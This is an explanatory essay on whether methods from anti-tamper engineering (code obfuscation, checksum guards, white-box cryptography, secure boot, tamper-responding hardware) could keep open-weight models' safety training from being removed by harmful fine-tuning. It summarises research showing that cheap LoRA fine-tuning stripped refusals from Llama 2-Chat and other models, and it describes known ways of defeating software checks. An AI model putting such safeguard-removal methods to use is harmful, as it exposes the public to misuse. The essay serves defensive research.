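# Can anti-tamper engineering protect the safety training of open-weight AI models from harmful fine-tuning?

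## Open weights, safety training and an attacker who owns the machine

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and change. Developers usually train the model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, but anyone with the weights can train it further, and a modest amount of further training is often enough to remove the refusals. Engineers in the much older field of anti-tamper design products such as games consoles, payment cards and weapons sold abroad to resist tampering by the people who possess them. Whether their methods can protect a model's safety training depends on how that training changes the weights and on what someone who downloads them can do.

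*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists many good reasons for wanting open weights. An organisation can run the model on its own premises when its data must not leave them, researchers can study the model's internals, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it to their own use. Most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their makers do not release the training data or the training pipeline.

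### What weights are and how training changes them

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by large tables of numbers, layer after layer, and produces a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The numbers in these tables are the model's weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, built in 2020, had 175 billion of them. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, and the download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to the trade news site Forkast. The model's refusals come from the same multiplications as its other answers, not from a list of forbidden topics in the file or a rule that the computer checks before answering.

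During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the maker runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its weights so that it predicts the text better. Models pick up most of their core knowledge at this stage (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Safety training usually comes afterwards. In the common approach, people or other AI models judge which outputs are safe, and reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards some outputs over others, makes the safe ones more likely (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*).

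Safety training mostly changes what a model tends to do with its knowledge. A model that has learned to decline certain questions about chemistry still has the chemistry it learned in pretraining. Some developers also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model or remove it afterwards, and the term safety training covers those efforts too.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, turning the original weights $\Phi_0$ into $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$. The trainer finds $\Delta\Phi$ by repeatedly computing which small adjustment to each weight would make the example answers more probable. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) points out the drawback that $\Delta\Phi$ has as many entries as the model itself. Full fine-tuning of GPT-3 took 1.2 terabytes of graphics-processor memory, and each customised copy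 filled another 350 gigabytes of storage.

Their remedy was low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The trainer freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that enters the layer and $h$ is the list that leaves it. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$, where $r$, the rank, is very small. A square matrix with GPT-3's width of 12,288 has about 151 million entries. With $r = 4$, $B$ and $A$ together have 98,304. Hu and colleagues also left most of the matrices unchanged, and so shrank the stored change from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

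$B$ starts out as all zeros, so training begins from the original model. At the end, the trainer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ to get an ordinary set of weights that runs as fast as before. Later variants such as *BaLoRA* (2026) build on the same scheme. LoRA is based on the idea that adapting a model to a new task takes a change with quite a simple structure, even when the model is huge. It is a general-purpose method that a hobbyist could use to improve a model's Welsh, but switching off refusals also takes only a simple change of this kind.

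### What a download takes out of the maker's hands

The maker of a closed model, which people can reach only through a website or a programming interface, can correct mistakes after release. Casper and colleagues give an example from April 2025, when outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, because copies on other people's disks would have kept working. That model had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

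The separate filter programs that companies often use to screen requests and answers are no more durable. A maker can publish filters alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use them, and Casper and colleagues describe them as trivial to disable. The maker also cannot watch for misuse or close an account. Tse and colleagues conclude that safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. But that training exists only in the values of the weights, which the downloader can edit.

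In October 2023, Lermen and colleagues gave an early demonstration of how little it takes to undo safety training. They applied harmful fine-tuning, which is further training meant to remove safeguards or add harmful abilities, to the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 70B had been the most capable open-weight model at its release, and Meta had invested heavily in the chat version's safety training. The fine-tuning used LoRA, one graphics processor and less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the altered one refused 5. A human annotator checked the count by reading the altered model's answers. The altered model also scored very slightly higher than the original on two tests of general ability. A simple prompt trick without fine-tuning was less effective, as the original Llama 2-Chat models still refused 35 to 55 percent of another set of harmful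 requests.

Counting refusals does not show how much a model would help a criminal, because an answer that does not refuse may still be useless. Lermen and colleagues themselves thought that the models of 2023 offered limited scope for misuse. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this problem in *TamperBench* by also scoring how specific and convincing the answers were, and still found at least one effective attack on each of 21 open-weight models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ten harmful examples were enough to collapse refusals in Gemma and Qwen models.

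Most of the models in these two papers are small, and there is less public evidence about the largest ones. The Combating Terrorism Center's summer 2026 article *Guardrails Under Test* cites a case in which refusals were removed from Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights, but adds that nobody has publicly established whether the newest frontier releases would resist. Size is itself an obstacle, since few people own the machines to run such a model, let alone retrain it.

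Tse and colleagues sort the people who use or modify a released model into four tiers, from ordinary users who never touch the weights up to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. They argue that the interaction between tiers matters more than any tier alone. A professional team can strip the model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

### Anti-tamper engineering and its attacker

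The US military has long faced a version of this problem because it sells weapons to foreign governments, which then hold the hardware. Its formal anti-tamper guidance dates to at least 1999. The current policy, the Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), defines the field as "systems engineering activities intended to prevent or delay exploitation" of critical program information, roughly the technology that gives a weapon its advantage. The harms it addresses include reverse engineering that leads to countermeasures, unintended technology transfer or alteration of the system.

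The same directive sets four aims: deter, impede, detect and respond. The Department of Defense's explainer *What Is Anti Tamper* defines them. Deterring means discouraging an attempt before it starts, and impeding means delaying one that is under way. Detecting means identifying that tampering has happened. Responding means taking an action or imposing a penalty after detection, such as erasing a device's keys when someone opens the case.

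A maker who releases only a file of weights can at least try to deter or delay harmful fine-tuning. Detection and response are harder to carry over to weights, because they need a component that stays active once the attacker has the file, and a file of numbers contains none.

Software companies face the same adversary, whom they call the "man at the end", meaning the person who ends up with the product. A plainer term is owner-attacker, an attacker with full control of the device that runs whatever is being protected. Collberg's *Engineering Code Obfuscation* gives the example of smart electricity meters. The utility company relies on them to measure usage and to connect or disconnect customers, but it installs them in the homes of people who would gain from a false reading.

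A remote attacker is in a much weaker position than one who owns the machine. *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (Basile, De Sutter and colleagues, 2023) explains that someone who breaks into a network starts with limited powers, perhaps only unprivileged access through a web server, and has to work up from there. From the start, an owner can pause the program, inspect its memory, run it in a simulator and rewrite it. The defender therefore cannot rely on any service running on that device, only on protections inside the software itself or on a remote server. A model that must work offline cannot depend on a server, so its protections must be in the weights, unless the maker can also count on special hardware.

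Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through a programming interface, so AI models also face remote attackers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work in which researchers removed a closed model's protections this way, so the weakness of safety training is not limited to open weights. But the company still holds the closed model, so it can inspect the training examples, refuse the job, and withdraw the altered version. An attacker who owns the machine works unobserved and can keep a clean copy of the original file, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

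*Automatic selection of protections to mitigate risks against software applications* (Canavese, Regano and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that protections can delay attacks but not prevent them, an assumption it reports is common in software protection research. Casper and colleagues take much the same view of AI models. They say an attacker with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

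It is hard to measure how much work a given defence adds for an attacker. Schrittwieser (2023), in *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, reviewed 571 papers on obfuscation, which makes programs harder to understand or change without altering what they do, and found no universally accepted way to measure a protection's strength. One reason is that an attacker with full control of the machine can reach the same goal in many ways, so a defence that withstands the attacks its designers anticipated may still fail against others.

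### What would count as success

If a defence of an open-weight model can at most delay attackers, it succeeds when removing the safeguard while keeping the model useful takes much more effort than it would without the defence, and when honest users can still get what they need from the model.

The condition "while keeping the model useful" matters because wrecking a model is easy. Hossain and colleagues count tampering as successful only if it weakens safeguards and general ability largely survives. Their main comparison allows at most a 10 percent relative drop on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. When they lifted that limit, some models agreed to harmful requests but had lost most of their competence, and one fell from 59 to 18 percent on the test. An attacker gains little from a model like that. By the same reasoning, a defence that ruined the model whenever someone tried to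 remove it would count as successful on this criterion.

Removing the safety training from a large model could cost under $200 in 2023, so even a tenfold increase would keep the price below $2,000. A defence is also limited by the alternatives available to attackers. Someone who finds one model too expensive to strip can switch to another of similar ability with weaker protection. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging a release by the risk it adds to what is already available. A strong defence on one model is most useful when no comparable unprotected model exists.

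The condition about honest users rules out some simple defences. Much of the value of open weights comes from being able to change them, so a maker who blocked all fine-tuning would protect the refusals but shut out the Welsh-speaking hobbyist. A maker who required a permanent internet connection would exclude the organisation that must keep its data on its premises. Software protection involves a similar trade-off. Canavese and colleagues look for protections that delay the attacker without slowing the program beyond a limit the defender sets, and they mention media players that offer only low-quality video on devices that cannot support full copy protection. Honest users can also benefit from a durable safeguard, because fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals.

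### Secrecy, integrity and behaviour

A defence also has to protect the right property of the code. One program that Canavese and colleagues analyse generates one-time passwords for services such as online banking. If the user enters the correct PIN, the program uses stored secrets to produce a password. An attacker gains little from reading the function that checks the PIN but a lot from altering it to accept any PIN, so that function needs integrity, meaning it must stay as its maker wrote it. The function that derives the key to the stored secrets needs confidentiality, because an attacker who learns the key doesn't need to change anything.

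Protection for model weights can mean secrecy or integrity. Secrecy means that users cannot read the weights. An ordinary open release gives this up immediately, though some designs try to recover it by encrypting or scrambling the weights in a way that still lets the model run. Integrity means that the weights in use are the ones the maker published. An honest user can confirm this by comparing a checksum, a short code computed from the whole file, but the check does not restrain an owner who wants to change the weights.

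The public is affected by how the model behaves, and keeping its weights secret or unchanged does not guarantee safe behaviour. Someone can obtain harmful answers without changing any weights, either by wording a request cleverly or by altering the intermediate values the model computes as it runs. Hossain and colleagues include the second attack in their tests. The first can also work on models whose weights are secret. Conversely, a developer can change many weights to improve a model's Welsh and, with care or luck, leave its refusals as they were. A perfect integrity check would block that harmless change along with the harmful ones.

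## How software is built to resist its own user

*Watermarking, tamper-proofing, and obfuscation* (Collberg and Thomborson, 2002) matches three attacks on software with three defences. Obfuscation makes a program hard to read, which hinders reverse engineering. Tamper-proofing makes a program stop working if someone changes it without permission. Watermarking helps trace a copy to its source, which helps against piracy but does not stop anyone from changing the program. Companies also use white-box cryptography, which hides a secret key inside running code, and renew their protections after release so that attackers have to start again.

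### Obfuscation

An obfuscated program has to do the same job as the original. *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1997) defines this to mean that if the original finishes normally, the obfuscated version must also finish and give the same output. If the original crashes or never ends, the obfuscated version may do anything. In either case, it may be slower and use more memory. The paper's obfuscator design takes Java files, the level of obfuscation the user wants and the largest slowdown the user will accept. It then applies one transformation after another until it reaches that level or the slowdown limit.

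The simplest transformations change only the layout, for example by deleting comments and replacing a name such as "checkLicence" with "a7". Others change how the program stores data. Where the original stored a number $x$, the new program might store $8x+3$ and adjust its arithmetic to match.

A third group hides the order in which the code runs. Control-flow flattening cuts a function into blocks, puts them side by side inside a loop, and uses a variable to select which block runs on each pass. The layout of the code then no longer shows which block follows which. An opaque predicate is a condition whose outcome the developer knows in advance but a reader has to work out. For any whole number $x$, the product $x(x+1)$ is even, so a branch that runs only when the product is odd never runs. The obfuscator can fill that branch with plausible junk, which the reader must study or prove irrelevant.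 *Manufacturing cheap resilient and stealthy opaque constructs*, a 1998 paper by the same three researchers, says that many control-flow transformations are only as strong as the opaque predicates inside them.

As Collberg and colleagues accepted, obfuscation can only delay a determined programmer, because the obfuscated program still contains everything the computer needs to run it. De Sutter (2025) points out in *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* that attackers seldom need to restore readable code, because they can often work around the protection instead. He adds that once someone publishes a tool for undoing a particular obfuscation, everyone can reuse it. Machine learning can now also reconstruct useful names for variables and functions, information that the 1997 scheme treated as lost for good.

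Obfuscation can help an attacker because it leaves recognisable traces. If a company obfuscates only its licence check, those traces show attackers where the check is. The protection tool that Canavese and colleagues built can therefore also obfuscate unimportant code, so that attackers have more places to search.

A program can also be encrypted, but the computer has to decrypt the code before running it. Collberg and colleagues concluded that encryption works only if decryption and execution both take place in hardware. Otherwise the owner can intercept the decrypted code.

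### Code that checks itself

Tamper-proofing starts from a different weakness, which *Protecting Software Code By Guards* (Chang and Atallah, 2001) illustrates with a typical registration scheme. The program prompts the user for a serial number and verifies it in a long series of steps, but a single instruction at the end determines whether the user may continue. An attacker who changes that instruction defeats the scheme, however elaborate the earlier steps are.

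They propose spreading many small pieces of code, called guards, throughout the program. A checksum guard combines the numbers that make up a stretch of code into a single value and compares it with the expected value. A repair guard overwrites a stretch of code with a clean copy before that code runs, which undoes any changes an attacker has made to it.

A small example shows how guards protect each other. Suppose a licence check, block C, consists of the numbers 12, 7, 30 and 5. Guard A checks that they add up to 54. If an attacker changes the 7 to a 9 so that the block accepts any licence, the total becomes 56 and A shuts the program down. The attacker could change A to ignore the mismatch, but A is also made of numbers, and guard B checks that they add up to 210. If the change brings that total to 198, B shuts the program down. Nothing checks B, so the attacker can change it too, and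 the attack succeeds after three changes instead of the one needed without guards.

The developer can close the gap by making A check B as well as C. Both guards are then protected, so the attacker has to disable them at the same time. Chang and Atallah call this a guard cycle and recommend linking all of a program's guards, so that each added guard makes an attack harder. A real guard also needs a better checksum than simple addition, because an attacker who changed the 7 to a 9 and the 30 to a 28 in the example would leave the total at 54.

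An attacker who owns a copy of the program can disable all the guards at once by editing the file before running it. Most of the work is finding every guard, so Chang and Atallah suggest that a guard cause a crash later, when it is hard to tell what went wrong, rather than raise an alarm immediately. Their tool inserts guards automatically and can arrange them differently in each copy of a program, so that an attack on one copy does not work on the others.

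The tool fitted 144 guards into a video converter without enlarging its 380-kilobyte file. The three test programs slowed down by less than 5 percent when each guard ran only once, but one slowed down by 32 percent when guards ran every time the program reached them. The paper reports no attempt to attack a guarded program.

*Tamper Resistant Software* (Aucsmith, 1996) described a design with fewer but more heavily protected checkers. Each checker is a small piece of encrypted code that decrypts itself part by part as it runs and verifies the program around it. Checkers in different programs also verify each other through a shared system program, so an attacker who wants to alter one program has to deal with the checkers in all of them. Each checker contains a secret key, because otherwise an attacker could replace the checker with software that always gave the expected answers.

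Aucsmith aimed only to make attacks by the computer's owner not worthwhile, and only if the owner did not use specialised hardware to analyse the machine. Aucsmith thought this protection adequate for applications of low to medium value.

### Why the check must do useful work

An attacker can remove a guard that the rest of the program does not need. Chang and Atallah criticised commercial products of the time for putting their protection in one module that was only loosely attached to the program. They wanted "code entanglement", meaning that even an attacker who had found roughly where a guard was should have trouble separating it from code that the program needs. Aucsmith's checkers split their tasks into small parts and interleave them. Tasks A, B and C run in the order abcabcabc rather than aaabbbccc, so an attacker cannot let one task finish and skip the others.

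A developer can go further and make the program's results depend on the checksum. Suppose the program in the example needs the number 100 to calculate a price. The developer stores 46 instead and has the program add guard A's total. With the original licence check, the result is 46 + 54 = 100. With the altered one, it is 102, so the price is wrong. The attacker has no yes-or-no decision to find and reverse, and deleting the guard leaves the program with 46 instead of 100.

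An attacker could still run the original program, notice that the total is always 54, and substitute that number. But they would have to do the same everywhere the program uses a checksum, and a protected program may contain hundreds. The method also requires running code to build the check into, and a file of model weights contains none.

*A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance* (Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji, 2005) showed how to defeat all such networks of checks. A checksum guard works only if the code it reads is the code the processor executes. The attack could make these differ on several widely used processors, so that an altered program ran while its guards checked the original code. The attack needed control of the operating system, which an owner already has, and the altered program ran at full speed.

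The attacker did not need to find or understand the guards, so adding more of them or hiding them better would not have helped. Wurster and colleagues noted that other forms of tamper resistance avoided the problem but generally relied on extra hardware or an outside party the developer trusts.

### Hiding a key inside running code

Many programs need a secret key, for instance to decrypt films that a customer has paid to watch. A standard cipher such as AES protects the key from someone who sees only the encrypted film, but not from someone who can read the computer's memory while the cipher is running, because the key is there too. In 2002 Stanley Chow and colleagues at the company Cloakware proposed a defense called white-box cryptography. They merged the key into the tables that the cipher uses for its calculations, so that it never appears in memory on its own.

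Take one step of a cipher that combines an input byte $x$ with a key byte $k$ and looks up the result in a public table $S$. The developer can work out the answer in advance for all 256 possible values of $x$ and store them in a new table:

$$T_1(x) = S(x \oplus k)$$

Here $\oplus$ is a way of combining two bytes bit by bit. The new table would give away $k$ immediately, because anyone could compare it with $S$. The developer therefore chooses a random scrambling $g$, applies it to the output of the first table, and builds the next table, $T_2$, so that it undoes the scrambling:

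$$T_1' = g \circ T_1, \qquad T_2' = T_2 \circ g^{-1}$$

Applying the two scrambled tables in turn gives $T_2(g^{-1}(g(T_1(x))))$, which equals $T_2(T_1(x))$, so the cipher still works. But someone watching the memory sees only scrambled values between the steps. The AES design by Chow and his colleagues turns a 16-byte key into about 770,000 bytes of tables.

In 2004, two years after the design appeared, Olivier Billet, Henri Gilbert and Charaf Ech-Chatbi showed that an attacker with the tables could recover the key in about $2^{30}$ steps, roughly a billion, which is very little work for a computer. Researchers later broke other published designs, and companies came to rely on designs they kept secret.

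The WhibOx contests tested how well secret designs hold up. Designers submitted source code for a cipher with a hidden key, without having to explain how it worked, and anyone could try to extract the key. Participants broke all 94 programs entered in the 2017 contest. Only 13 lasted more than a day, and the best lasted 28 days. Three AES programs survived the 2019 contest, but Louis Goubin, Matthieu Rivain and Junwei Wang broke them afterwards. The 2021 contest used a digital signature algorithm instead of AES, and participants broke all 97 entries.

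Some attackers do not need to extract the key, because they can copy all the tables and use them to decrypt whatever the original program could. Developers try to prevent this by tying the tables to the rest of the program, which brings back the problem of entanglement.

### Renewing protection after release

A cipher that survives 28 days may be good enough for a company that changes its keys every week. Regano, Canavese and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Assessment of the Code Comprehension Effort Needed to Attack Programs*, note that a new version of a program forces attackers to start almost from the beginning, so an attack can fail just by taking too long. Chang and Atallah observed that many developers need to protect a new product only until they have sold enough copies.

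To renew a protection, companies need to vary it with each release rather than repackage it, or attackers can reuse most of what they learned from the last one. They also need to check the result each time. De Sutter warns that some protections depend heavily on the details of the code around them, and that a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, may remove part of an obfuscation when it optimises the code. A combination of protections that suited one version may therefore be weaker in the next.

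A company can also keep some or all of a program on its own server. Collberg and colleagues considered it safest to run the whole program there, because users then never get a copy to study. A compromise is to keep only the valuable part on the server and run the rest on the user's computer. Canavese and colleagues include two other online methods in their tool. With code mobility, the server sends pieces of the program only when the program needs them. With remote attestation, the program sends the server evidence that nobody has altered it, and the server can react if the evidence looks wrong. But the attacker controls the computer that sends the evidence, and may be able to fake it unless a key held in hardware signs it.

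Neither updates nor online checks have any hold on someone who keeps a complete old version that works offline.

### What mathematics rules out and what it allows

The protections described so far rely on attackers not finding a shortcut. Cryptographers wanted an obfuscator with a proof of security instead. Ideally, someone who had the obfuscated program could learn no more from it than from choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. Researchers call this virtual black-box obfuscation. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve it for every program.

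Their proof uses a program C that contains two secret random numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. C returns $\beta$ if the input is $\alpha$, and 0 for any other input. Someone who can only try inputs will almost certainly see only zeros. If $\alpha$ is 128 bits long, a trillion attempts have about one chance in $3 \times 10^{26}$ of finding it. A second program, D, takes another program as input, runs it on $\alpha$, and returns 1 if the answer is $\beta$.

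Anyone who has the code of C, however scrambled, can give it to D and get a 1, while someone who has only the sealed box has no code to give. Scrambling cannot prevent this, because the scrambled code must still work. Barak and his colleagues then combined C and D into a single program that reveals a secret to anyone who has its code in any form.

The programs in the proof are artificial. The result rules out a universal obfuscator, but it does not show that a particular licence check or key is impossible to hide. For a few simple tasks, such as checking a password, cryptographers have found obfuscation methods with security proofs. Chang and Atallah, writing in the same year, knew of the result and still thought practical obfuscation was worthwhile as a way to delay attackers.

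Barak and his colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It concerns two programs of the same size that always give the same output for the same input. For example, one might calculate $(x+1)^2$ and the other $x^2+2x+1$. An indistinguishability obfuscator turns each into a new program so that no feasible computation can determine which original a new program came from.

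This kind of obfuscation does not guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. It hides a secret in a program if another program of the same size could do exactly the same job without containing the secret. The obfuscated forms of the two programs are indistinguishable, so the first cannot reveal the secret. If every program that does the job has to expose the secret, this kind of obfuscation does not help.

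For years, the proposed constructions depended on new and poorly tested mathematical assumptions, and researchers broke many of these constructions. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build an indistinguishability obfuscator that is secure if four assumptions are true, all of which cryptographers had reason to trust. Each assumption is, roughly, that a certain kind of mathematical problem is too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

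Cryptographic obfuscation is still not practical because its construction uses several layers of cryptography, each of which greatly increases the program's size and running time. De Sutter described it in 2025 as "far from ready for widespread general use in practice". Even an efficient version would only hide what is inside a program. The owner could still add code around the program or use its output however they liked.

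### Measuring how strong a protection is

Without proofs, developers have to measure how much a protection delays an attacker. Collberg and colleagues proposed three criteria in 1997. Potency is how much harder the program becomes for a person to understand, resilience is how well the obfuscation resists automatic tools, and cost is the extra time and memory that the program uses. They later added stealth, meaning how well the protected code blends in with the rest. They defined potency as

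$$T_{\text{pot}}(P) = \frac{E(P')}{E(P)} - 1$$

where $P$ is the original program, $P'$ is the obfuscated one, and $E$ is some measure of complexity, such as the length of the program.

The potency of an obfuscation, meaning the proportional increase in a program's complexity, depends on how complexity is measured. When Regano and colleagues obfuscated a small arithmetic quiz, its length rose from 219 lines to 1,024, a potency of about 3.7. Its cyclomatic complexity, which is based on the number of decisions in a program, rose from 40 to 268, a potency of 5.7. Neither number measures how long an attack would take. Software engineers designed these measures for ordinary code, and an obfuscator can raise them by adding junk code that an attacker recognises at once. De Sutter also objects that the measures don't account for the attacker's goal. Someone looking for a key may not need to understand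 the program.

Some researchers have therefore timed people as they attack protected programs. Regano and colleagues asked 152 master's students in Turin to find and fix a bug in small programs, with 70 minutes for each obfuscated one. Each student worked on one program with a single form of control-flow flattening and another with two forms layered together. Depending on the program, 64 to 88 percent of students succeeded against a single form and 33 to 62 percent against both. The odds of success against both forms were less than a fifth of the odds against the weaker form alone.

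The effect on time was much smaller. Students who succeeded against both layers took about six minutes longer, or 14 percent, a barely statistically significant difference. Those who had already attacked one obfuscated program finished the next about seven minutes faster, so a little practice saved about as much time as the extra layer added. But these times exclude the students who failed, most of whom worked until time ran out, so they probably understate the delay. The students had an advantage over real attackers because they received readable source code, but most had less than three months' experience of reverse engineering.

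Other experiments show that more sophisticated protections are not always better. *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency* (Ceccato) covers five experiments with students at four universities and reports that simply renaming variables and functions hindered attackers more than opaque predicates did. In an experiment cited by Regano and colleagues, merging variables made attacks take six times as long. These results are hard to compare because each applies to a particular technique, program and task. Newer work also tends to use short pieces of code. For example, *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) asked people to predict the output of individual functions.

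Much of the research does not measure how strong the protection is. Schrittwieser's survey, which De Sutter co-wrote, included 248 papers that built an obfuscation for legitimate software. Of these, 79 percent measured the protection's overhead, 39 percent measured potency and 16 percent measured resilience. More than a third of the 248 reported no measurement of strength. Only seven of the survey's 571 papers both introduced a new technique and tested how attackers might adapt to it.

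The survey found only 20 papers with human experiments. Three of the experiments involved professional experts in software protection, and five papers had experiments that lasted at least one working day. Most researchers also lack access to the most advanced commercial tools. Published experiments may therefore underestimate the best available protections, but they may also overestimate how well any protection would resist a skilled attacker who has weeks to work on it.

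## How hardware protects keys and decides what code may run

Software that checks itself depends on an operating system and memory that the owner controls. Engineers can avoid this weakness by putting the first check and the secret keys inside a chip, where the owner cannot easily read or change them. Phones, games consoles and payment terminals work this way. Their owners can still attack them, but must defeat the chip's protections as well as the software's.

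### From power-on to approved code

When someone turns on a games console, its processor first runs a short program called the boot ROM. The manufacturer builds it into the silicon, so no later update can change it. The Xbox One's boot ROM takes up about 64 kilobytes, about 19 of them executable code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One*. The boot ROM mainly loads the next program from ordinary storage, where an owner could have altered it, and checks that program before running it.

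The check uses a digital signature. Before release, the maker runs the program through a hash function, which condenses a file of any size into a short number that changes if the file changes. The maker then uses a private key, which never leaves its premises, to compute a signature from this number. The device contains the matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot create them. If an owner changes even one byte of the program, the hash no longer matches the signature, and the device will not run the program. The public key does not have to be secret, but it must be unchangeable, because an owner who replaced it with their own could approve any program.

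Each approved program then checks the one after it. Xbox One Research's *Bootloaders* lists the stages that follow the boot ROM on the Xbox One: two more programs on a small security processor, then one that starts the rest of the console, and finally one that prepares the operating system. Engineers call this process secure boot and the sequence of programs a chain of trust. The boot ROM and the keys built into the chip are the root of trust. Nothing checks them, so a failure there undermines every later check.

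A device also needs secret keys, for example to decrypt its own software. The factory can write these into fuses, tiny links in the chip that it can burn once and never restore. Good designs limit when a program can use each key. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), which reports a talk by the Xbox security engineer Tony Chen, explains that only the boot ROM can reach the Xbox One's global key, so no program can retrieve it by the time a game is running.

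Secret keys also make sealed storage possible, meaning stored data that only approved software can open. One common method is for the chip to keep a running record of everything that has started since power-on. If $s_i$ is the program at stage $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, the record after that stage is

$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(s_i))$$

where $\|$ means joining two numbers end to end and $m_0$ is a fixed starting value. The chip then calculates the storage key from the final record $m_n$ and a secret $k$ in its fuses:

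$$K = F(k, m_n)$$

$F$ is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. If an owner manages to start an altered program, $m_n$ changes, so $K$ changes and the stored data decrypts to noise. A legitimate update also changes $m_n$, so the device has to prepare the stored data for the new version before installing the update. The Xbox One's security processor holds hashes of the boot stages in registers, much as the security chips in ordinary PCs do.

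Signatures alone do not stop an owner from going back to an old version. If version 7 of the system software has a flaw and version 8 fixes it, version 7 still carries a valid signature. To prevent this, the maker can have the chip burn another fuse with each important security update and reject any software whose number is lower than the count of burned fuses. Microsoft used fuses this way on the Xbox 360. But *SoK*, a survey of attacks on circuit boards by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, reports that a programming mistake in the check let attackers return a console to a vulnerable version within a day.

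Their survey also explains why the chip is a sensible place for the root of trust. The parts on a circuit board are between a hundred and a million times larger than those inside a chip, so an attacker can change them with a soldering iron and other inexpensive tools. A chip may have more than a billion transistors, and an attacker has to work out which ones matter before altering any. Encrypting and checking everything that enters or leaves the chip forces the attacker to attack its interior, which is harder. Cryptography cannot protect the simplest inputs, though, such as the power supply.

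### Enclosures that erase their keys

Some devices also protect their keys with a physical barrier. A tamper-evident enclosure, such as a case with a numbered seal, shows that someone has opened it. This helps a bank that inspects its equipment, but an attacker who owns the device has no reason to report a broken seal. A tamper-responding enclosure detects an intrusion and erases the keys.

An early example was the VISA security module, which banks used to generate and check customers' PINs. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, describe it as basically a safe with a microcomputer inside. Opening the lid cut the power to the memory that held the keys. Banks used the module to keep PINs from their own programmers, so that a bank could argue in a dispute that no employee had known the customer's number.

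Attackers could drill through the lid instead of opening it, so manufacturers added light and tilt sensors. They later embedded the electronics in hard epoxy resin, but someone left alone with a module for a few minutes could scrape the resin away, according to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*. IBM responded by winding fine wire around the electronics before adding the resin. Cutting through the resin would break the wire, which would make the device erase its keys.

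The IBM 4758, a security computer on a card that plugs into a larger machine, refined this idea. Four overlapping zigzag conductors run through a plastic sheet around its electronics. The material that seals the sheet in is chemically similar to the sheet, so someone trying to dissolve or scrape off that material is likely to break a conductor. The card also has sensors for abnormal voltage, radiation and temperature. Cold is a danger because memory chips below about −20 °C can keep their contents for many minutes without power, which might give an attacker time to get through the barrier.

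Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues designed the IBM 4758 card so that its hardware erased the keys directly, because they considered software too slow and unreliable for the job (*Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor*, 2001). The card might not have enough power to erase its flash memory, which held larger amounts of data. They therefore encrypted that data with a key in battery-backed memory. The card could erase this key almost instantly, which made the data useless.

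One-way locks protect the card's secrets from its own software. A separate small processor locks certain areas of memory before each boot stage passes control to the next, and only a reset unlocks them. A fault in an application therefore does not expose the secrets of the programs that started it. Each card also generates its own initial secret in the factory, so breaking a few cards does not reveal the secrets of the others.

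These protections made the card slower and less convenient. The sealed package trapped heat, which limited the speed of the components inside, and mandatory tests of the random-number generator added more than 20 seconds to each start. In 2001, researchers at the University of Cambridge knew of no physical attack on the card, but that year they extracted a key without opening the card, by exploiting weaknesses in the banking software that IBM supplied for it.

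Smith, Perez and colleagues report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that the 4758 was the first device to reach the highest level of the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware, then called FIPS 140-1. The current version, FIPS 140-3, also has four levels. According to Corsec's *FIPS 140-3*, Level 1 requires production-grade components, Level 2 also requires tampering to leave evidence, and Level 3 adds detection of tampering and a response to it. AMD's *Physical Security* states that Level 4 extends detection and response to the whole enclosure and requires protection against faults induced by an attacker. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* reports that Level 3 is common for the keys behind website certificates, while Level 4 is used almost exclusively in defence, intelligence and high-value finance.

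NIST, the US standards institute that publishes FIPS 140-3, calls the standard's security levels "qualitative". A Level 3 or 4 certificate shows a buyer which protections a laboratory has examined, but not how much money or time an attack would take.

### Cheap attacks on tamper-resistant chips

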